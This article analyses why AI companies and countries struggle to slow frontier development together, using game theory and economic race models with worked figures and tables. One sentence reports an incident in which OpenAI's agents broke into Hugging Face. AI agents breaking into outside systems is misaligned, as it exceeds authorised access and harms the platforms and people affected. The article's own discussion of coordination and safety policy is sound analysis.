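# Global coordination of high-stakes AI decisions under competitive pressure

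## Why no company or country can slow down alone

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable AI models of their time. At the end of 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Their governments also compete for economic and military advantage. Many people in the field, including some who lead these companies, think that models are gaining capabilities faster than anyone is learning to keep them safe. But a company that slowed down by itself would fall behind rivals who might be no more careful, and the danger would remain. Global coordination of high-stakes AI decisions is the attempt to get competitors to make these decisions jointly.

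*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies in July 2026, described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper on AI races, counted 1,386 signers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which speeds up each further step. They asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The opposite policy, racing, is to develop capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work.

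Nothing physically prevents a company from slowing down tomorrow, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), which then lists the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. Investors add pressure too. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that AI stocks fell in the week after company leaders called for a slower pace, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

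### Who decides, and what they decide

At present, AI companies make most of the important decisions. The American and Chinese governments matter more than other governments because they have legal power over nearly all the leading developers. Most other states use AI that somebody else built. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, warns that this disparity can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers, even though a serious failure could harm people anywhere. Scientists inside and outside the companies judge what is dangerous. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, can test models and check what companies report about them without revealing a company's secrets to its competitors.

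Five kinds of decision recur throughout the debate:

- Starting a large training run. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a large run commits enormous compute to a model whose abilities nobody can fully predict.
- Using a new model for AI research. A company can do this privately, months before any release, and it is here that recursive self-improvement would take hold.
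- Releasing a model to customers. This brings in revenue and exposes the public to misuse and accidents, but the company can still withdraw the model.
- Publishing a model's weights. Anyone can then copy and modify them, and the company cannot call them back.
- Stopping after a warning sign, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

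A developer always gives something up by being cautious. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, distinguishes the money spent on testing and safeguards from the possible loss of a first-mover advantage. That advantage may be small, because companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some industries they do better than the pioneer. If being first brings little advantage in AI, there is less pressure to cut corners. The paper's analysis, like most of what follows, assumes that being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

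### One choice, two games

A small example from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how the trap works and when it is weaker than it looks. The paper is about states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In the example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell below lists A's payoff first, in arbitrary units.

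| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. A promise to slow down does not help, because each side does better by breaking it.

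Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers make racing look better than it is. They cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone. They cut it from 4 to 3 for a side that races alone, because rivals can steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, so the winner may not gain lasting dominance. They raise it from 3 to 5 when both sides slow down, because cooperation reduces the risks and may also lower the chance of war.

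| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A now does better by slowing if B slows (5 rather than 3), but still does better by racing if B races (1 rather than 0). It is therefore stable for both to slow or for both to race, and which happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

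Askell and her co-authors give a rule for how confident A must be that B will slow before A should slow too. If *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will slow, then in the stag hunt slowing is worth 5*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Slowing is better when *p* is greater than one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 2. Slowing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so A is better off racing even if it is certain that B will slow.

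The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance through fines, legal liability or a reward for restraint. Repeated dealings can partly do this, because a rival can retaliate later for a betrayal. In a stag hunt the payoffs already favour restraint, but the parties need assurance that others will hold back too, which inspections, open records and a history of kept promises can supply. Askell and colleagues add that a company that shows more trust tends to receive more, while visible suspicion breeds suspicion. They also point out that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma will solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

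The first two revisions are not enough to turn the first table into the second. With payoffs of 3 for slowing together, 3 for racing alone and 1 for racing together, A is indifferent if certain that B will slow, and prefers to race if there is any doubt. The result therefore depends on the last revision, which raises the payoff for slowing together from 3 to 5, and that comes close to assuming that cooperation will work. The same rivals may also face different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Companies might therefore readily agree on how to test a model and still refuse to delay training one.

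### The case that slowing costs too much

Many opponents of a slowdown would accept neither table because they think competition does good. They can argue that capable AI could speed up medicine and economic growth, so every year of delay would harm people it could have helped. AI could also give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, and if an authoritarian state is going to pursue that advantage anyway, a democracy that holds back puts its own security at risk. Safety researchers may also need the strongest models, both to study and to use as research assistants, in which case a slowdown would hold back the work it is supposed to help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out these arguments before rejecting the conclusion. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, but they deny that any country is in that position.

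People who want to slow down accept much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would deny people those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The sceptics' case also has more general support, because a failure to coordinate harms the public only when the competitors harm third parties, as polluters do. Companies in a price war, for example, would all earn more if they stopped, but their customers benefit from the lower prices.

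A sceptic thinks that racing together has a higher payoff than slowing together. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and it leaves nothing for an agreement to fix. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game that starts out this way, since in each round two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. But unsafe players also run a risk, which builds up over the race, of losing everything. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the game stops being a deadlock once the risk of disaster over the race exceeds about 13%.

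| Risk that an always-unsafe player loses everything | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 13% | Both race, and both are better off for it |
| About 13% to 51% | Both race, though both would gain from restraint |
| About 52% to 92% | Both race or both play safe, depending on expectations |
| Above about 92% | Both play safe |

So a sceptic and an advocate of pacing can reason equally well and still disagree, because they start from different estimates of the danger. The percentages apply only to this game and are not forecasts. The game also overstates the benefit of restraint, because disaster in it strikes only the player who took the risk. A catastrophe from AI could also strike the careful developer, and slowing down alone would then protect it much less. Blomquist and colleagues describe safety as a public good for this reason. Everyone shares the benefit while the developer bears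 the cost, so each developer is tempted to rely on the others' efforts. They allow an exception for a great power, which may have so much at stake that it pays for some safety measures even if no one else does.

Leaders may also see falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as distant and only possible. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a theoretical study of coordination failures, argues that they will then act to avoid the loss they feel sure of, which intensifies the race.

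### The parts of a joint decision

Any agreement to slow down needs a limit or trigger that defines what the parties have promised and when it applies, such as a ceiling on the compute in a training run, a test result that obliges a company to pause, or a fixed waiting period before release. It also needs a way to check that each party is complying (verification) and a consequence for breaking it (enforcement). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat these two separately because verification lets the parties see what a rival is doing, while enforcement changes what the rival gains by doing it.

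The prisoner's dilemma above shows how penalties and inspections work together. Suppose the penalty for being caught racing is 3 and inspectors catch half of those who race, so the expected penalty is 1.5. Racing alone now brings 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from slowing together. Racing when the other side also races brings 0.5, still more than the 0 from slowing alone. The game is now a stag hunt, in which A will slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If inspectors catch every violation, racing brings 1 or −1, and slowing is better whatever the other side does. If either the penalty or the inspections are removed, the original payoffs return.

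The trigger may be harder to define than this arithmetic suggests. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that people may not be able to tell which capabilities are dangerous until a model already has them.

### Four levels of coordination

A single company can act alone. For example, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Such steps are easiest when they barely weaken the company's competitive position, and they can prepare for larger steps by giving rivals something to check.

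Companies can do more by agreeing on shared safety standards or a common limit on the pace of AI development than by acting alone. But such an agreement doesn't bind companies that decline to sign, and competition law may forbid parts of it.

A national rule binds every company under one government, so no domestic competitor gains by ignoring it. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation and liability are largely why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Governments also have means that companies lack. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* mentions classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and other weapons, and the ability to work with foreign partners. However, developers can move abroad to avoid a national rule, and foreign rivals are not bound by it.

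Only an agreement among states can cover rivals in other countries. It is also the hardest arrangement to enforce, because no higher authority can punish a breach, and a state may be able to hide a training run or copy a model in secret. Amodei's plan also moves from one company's commitment to coordination within democracies and then to agreement with authoritarian governments, though he does not insist on that order.

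As of early December 2026, most moves toward a coordinated slowdown are voluntary. The four biggest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the industry to regulate itself, and President Trump described it as "morally binding". No law or treaty yet holds the competitors to a common pace. The American and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of AI but have not announced one.

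## Models of a race between companies

In the tables above, each developer chooses once between two options. In practice, companies choose how fast to go, watch their rivals, and can change course. Several economists have modelled races with these features to work out when companies would slow down voluntarily and how much a common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once) would add. These models are useful because readers can trace each conclusion to the assumption that produces it, but they don't forecast what AI companies will do.

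### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of the problem. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

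If μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. If μ is small, corner-cutting decides it. Armstrong and colleagues solved the game under three assumptions about what the teams know. For μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
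| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is and drops precautions until the runner-up would no longer gain by chasing it. The leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but takes almost no precautions when a rival is close. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell when the race is close, so they never have this reason to take extreme risks.

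Extra teams can also lower the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take fewer safety precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The 2013 finding that public knowledge makes the race more dangerous assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes this assumption, so that a small lead only improves a team's chances. Teams that then learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close together cut corners on safety. Public knowledge is therefore the more dangerous condition only if a small lead guarantees a win, which makes the 2013 finding a weak argument for secrecy. The finding also comes from a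 one-round game, in which no team can see a rival speed up and respond.

### Choosing a speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, models two companies that respond to each other. Each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety work advances separately at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe can occur given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each unit of a company's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β, with α larger than β. If both race, each company's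 profit grows by α − β a year.

Suppose the two companies are exactly at the threshold, the hazard above it is a constant λ per year, and both companies discount future profit at rate *r*.

If they pace together at speed *g*, they stay on the threshold and run no risk. Profits grow at *g*(α − β), so the whole future stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times the current year's profit. If they race together, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, and the stream is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

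λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the hazard from racing, and the right side is the extra growth from racing. The discount rate cancels out. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, profits grow by 10% a year under racing and 5% under pacing, so the companies do better by pacing together once the hazard exceeds 5% a year. At a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit. Racing is worth about 14 times at a hazard of 2%, 10 times at 5%, and under 7 times at 10%.

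The prisoner's dilemma showed that two companies can both prefer an outcome and still fail to reach it. The paper's main theorem therefore gives cutoffs for when a pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The right-hand column uses *g* = 0.5, α = 0.30 and β = 0.20.

| Hazard above the threshold | Which pattern is an equilibrium | In the example |
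|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 5% to 15% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 15% a year |

The lower cutoff is the break-even point worked out above. Below it, permanent pacing cannot last, because a company that starts racing gets at least the payoff of joint racing, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh prove the stronger result that if companies are impatient enough, no scheme of threats and rewards can produce anything but racing. They would have to be very impatient, though. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard together would have to exceed 130% a year.

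The upper cutoff contains only α. If a company leads at the threshold and its rival will race regardless, the leader can avoid all danger until the rival catches up by slowing to *g*, but it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α a year. In joint pacing it would get some of this back, because a slower rival does less damage to its profits. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only at a higher hazard than slowing together. Between the cutoffs, the companies are in a stag hunt. They can sustain joint pacing by both threatening to race for ever if either departs from it, and the threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium.

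The same three regions appear if the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. In that case, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally costly. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because pacing then sacrifices less growth. In the example, they fall to 2% and 6% a year when *g* = 0.8.

These results assume that the companies start at the threshold. If they have already passed it, they have to pause until safety work catches up, and what they have built remains dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 10% a year and a discount rate of 15%, two equally advanced companies prefer pausing to racing only if the pause would last less than about 3.2 years. If it would last longer, they race, even in the equilibrium with pacing. Racing companies move further past the threshold every year, so an industry that waits too long can lose the option of slowing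 down voluntarily.

The model also takes *g* as fixed. Sceptics who think that safety researchers need the strongest AI models would object that *g* falls when companies slow down, and the paper does not answer this objection.

### What a rival cannot see

The threat that a rival will race does not deter a company from exceeding the pace if the rival cannot detect it. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so competitors learn about them late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this delay as a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. A company can race in secret during the lag and gain a capability advantage of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can start racing once it notices, but it never closes the gap.

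Pacing can survive longer periods of secrecy when the danger is greater. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15%, companies can sustain pacing at a hazard of 5.5% a year if the lag is no longer than about six months. At 6% they can tolerate a lag of a year, and at 10% nearly six years. Below 5% pacing fails however short the lag, and above 15% it survives any lag. Hidden capabilities therefore do the most harm when companies only weakly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before release. Their analysis treats unreleased AI models as harmless, which understates the stakes because recursive self-improvement would begin before any release.

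*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a harsher case, in which a company that stops can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. The company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and it remains exposed to the danger created by the rival's progress. If the average delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both keep racing until a catastrophe, which is certain to happen. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, both always stop early enough that catastrophe is not certain.

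In the next version of the model, each company doubts whether its rival is willing to stop. If they have little trust in each other, neither stops and the race ends in ruin, but with a lot of trust, two willing companies very probably both stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can first prevent coordination and then make it possible again. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to carry on until it finds out, and if both reason this way, neither stops on the agreed date. When detection is faster still, a company can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will follow almost immediately. In one example, each company puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%. Coordination fails once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, and becomes possible again only below about 0.6.

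This is consistent with the older finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two findings concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by adjusting their precautions. In the newer model, a company learns what its rival has done and can respond by doing the same. An inspector who reported whether each company had kept to a limit, but not how close the race was, would provide the helpful information without the harmful kind.

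### How much slower a common rule would be

Fudenberg and Koh show when companies would pace themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how far racing companies would depart from the pace they would choose together. It models three companies going through a takeoff, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each company devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses what share goes to capability research. The rest is used to serve customers.

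Danger comes both from having capable models and from training stronger ones. Safety research adds knowledge each month, which makes every later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

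Two forces make the companies go too fast for their collective good. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a company's speed endangers all three companies, but each counts only its own loss. The second is the contest for the prize. A company that arrives earlier takes some of the chance of winning from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing because one of the companies would win the prize anyway.

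To compare these forces, Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the takeoff before a company accepted it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. Companies deciding together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets a month's discounting. A racing company would demand 8.3 points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of these, the hazard externality for 0.5, and the contest for about 7.5. The results are as follows:

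| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate decisions, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgement. He assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that split. He also assumed the size of the prize and that compute doubles every six months. The model therefore estimates what a common rule would achieve if a race would probably end in catastrophe, but it is not evidence that a race would end that way.

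Limiting research to 0.06% of compute nearly halts it at first. But compute grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, so by the end this share is more than three times the compute a racing company used for research at the start. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, although a slowdown might well put off the investors who pay for the compute.

How much the contest matters depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

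### Measures that fall short of a common rule

If one company alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. This suggests that unilateral restraint can help, but with a smaller prize, rivals could respond to modest restraint by speeding up. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common pace would not hold in the model, because each would gain by breaking it.

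Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and a company gains as much from speed as it did before. The accord's safety audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5% but still raced, it would put the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%. When Gan makes safety research more productive, companies also race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

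The accord does not require any particular safety spending, so these figures illustrate what audits might do rather than measure their effect. They also omit the possible benefit that outside evaluators already working inside the companies could later check compliance with a limit on speed. Detection is what makes pacing sustainable in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Gan's most unexpected result is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, even with no such rule in place. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance a single shared frontier, bringing the benefits and the dangers forward for everyone in the same proportion. A company weighing its own gains and losses would therefore strike the same balance as the industry as a whole.

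Real publication would fall well short of this because companies publish late, which gives them back a head start, and keep some research private. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out harm by people who misuse published research. The result identifies what drives the race, but it is a poor guide to whether companies should publish everything.

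### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, a race between two companies is much slower than one between three. Two companies use 11% of their compute for capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while three use 50% and face a 75% probability. Four or five companies go as fast as they can, using 95% of their compute for capability research and facing an 81% probability. These figures are for a given amount of danger divided among the companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises for up to five companies.

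*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

Polborn, one of these three economists, had earlier found the opposite. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), competitors choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown limit it destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the most reckless competitor's choice, so an extra competitor does not add danger by itself. An extra competitor does make it less likely that being slightly more reckless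 will decide who wins. Polborn concludes that having two competitors is worst and having a single developer is safest.

This conclusion holds only if competitors fear catastrophe more than they want to win. In Polborn's equations, the incentive to be reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)*v* / (*N*(*N* + *v*)), where *N* is the number of competitors and *v* is the value of winning to the competitor who wants it most, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. If *v* is 0.1, the expression falls from 0.024 with two competitors to 0.022 with three and 0.016 with five. If *v* is 10, it rises from 0.42 to 0.51 and 0.53. Adding a third competitor increases the incentive to be reckless whenever *v* is above 1.

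A merger that turned three frontier companies into two would therefore reduce the danger in Gan's model and might increase it in Polborn's. The safest inference is that two competing companies are enough to produce a dangerous race, so having few competitors does not remove the need for a common rule.

### If the danger is smaller

Gan also runs his model with a 25% probability of catastrophe under racing. A common rule lowers this to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 before. The contest also accounts for less of the gap, 44% on average.

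The calibration fails at probabilities below about 11.8%, because the hazard externality and discounting alone would push companies past the assumed research share of 50%, and a contest of any strength would push them further. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, which are below this threshold, but they did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, for which the figure should be higher. Racing can still be harmful below the threshold. At a probability of 5%, delaying a full-speed takeoff by a month would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.31 points, a little more than the 0.25 that companies deciding together would require to accept the delay. By the same proportion, they would no longer have a reason to slow down from full speed at a probability of around 4%.

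The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If Gan shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months and keeps the strength of the contest at its original value, the companies put 95% of their compute into capability research.

Whether slowing down helps depends mostly on whether safety research works. Delay helps in Gan's model because knowledge accumulates, and he chose the rate of learning so that a year's pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the companies. Similarly, pacing amounts to a standstill unless Fudenberg and Koh's threshold keeps rising. An argument for a slowdown therefore needs a reason to think the extra time would produce better safety methods.

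Both models measure outcomes by the companies' own gains and losses. A government that also counted the lives of the public would want to slow down at levels of danger below these cutoffs, though it might want to go faster if it counted the benefits of earlier AI to patients and customers.

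## Models of an agreement between rival countries

A government that imposes a common rule on its own companies has to consider how much they can slow down before a foreign competitor overtakes them.

### How far one country can slow alone

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed further, he says in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), those projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if the projects avoided disaster, China could "militarily dominate democracies".

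Current estimates suggest that the leading country could delay very little without falling behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best public closed models with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Suppose that China as a whole is 93 days behind and advances as fast as the American companies did. If those companies stopped, China would catch up in 93 days. If they continued at half speed, it would catch up in 186 days, and they would make 93 days' worth of progress in that time. Either way, they would end up 93 days behind where racing would have taken them. A country's lead therefore limits its total delay, whether it stops completely or only slows down.

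Amodei hopes that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" for safety work. A three-month lead would cover a quarter of one year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and a lead of that length would cover about half a year's slowdown. By Amodei's own rule, democracies need either a longer lead or China's cooperation to get the time he wants. He has asked for both, but the two requests are hard to reconcile. His plan would deny China advanced chips, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing's response was hostile.

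The gap between open and closed models is a poor measure of the gap between countries, though. Companies in both countries may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and China's best model may not be open. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so the same method would put the United States three months behind China in open-weight models. The figure also depends on release dates, since Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and the other 29 days passed afterwards.

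In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a few months' lead in research matters less than compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and a leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could therefore give up part of its lead and still match its rival's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. This argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its compute and American companies cannot. Parrack also warns that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models or copy the methods behind them.

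In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. But according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, but it does not count a pause among them.

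### When the follower overtakes

The calculation above assumed that a follower keeps its speed until it catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes instead that the follower progresses through both its own research and diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows. A follower six months behind then needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the same ratio applied to Raschka's 93 days, the budget would be about six months.

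However, that doubling is an assumption. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of diffusion to fit them. The fit implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, a share nobody has measured.

A leader can slow down and stay ahead as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. In Gan's calibration, this requires the leader to spend only about 0.86% of its compute on capability research. The common rule in his model of three companies set research at 0.06%, the best pace for domestic competitors. That is too slow when a rival abroad is racing, because the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

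The 0.86% figure is probably lower than what the leader needs. It is based on the assumption that the follower's own research is no faster than 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but by Parrack's figures, China has about 11% of American compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a leader with nine times as much compute can do research three times as fast. If both countries use their compute equally well, the leader would have to use about 5.6% of its compute for research to stay ahead.

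Governments can also lengthen the lead. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, raises the catch-up time in Gan's model from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents chip controls, raises it to only 13.3 months.

### National rules that raise the danger abroad

A rule can make the leading country's own AI safer and still make the world less safe. In Gan's model, one rule caps the monthly hazard, so companies slow down when their work becomes too dangerous. Another makes them do their research with an AI model that is some months old, which weakens recursive self-improvement. Without a foreign rival, these rules would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. With a rival racing, they raise the global probability (middle column).

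| What the leading country does while its rival races | Global probability if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Global probability if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Caps the monthly hazard | 97% | 99% |
| Does research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

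The two harmful rules mostly take effect late in the takeoff, when models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then has time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. A fixed division of compute spreads the delay over the whole period instead.

The last column shows how much these results depend on the follower never finishing. Gan's main case assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If it cannot, almost nothing the leader does alone helps much.

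An agreement makes a short pause only slightly safer. In the main case, the probability of catastrophe is 27% if both countries pause for 12 months, compared with 29% if only the leader pauses. But an agreement lets the countries pause for longer, which the leader cannot do alone without losing its position. The probability falls to 7% after a joint pause of 24 months and to 2.3% after 36.

### Racing towards an expected disaster

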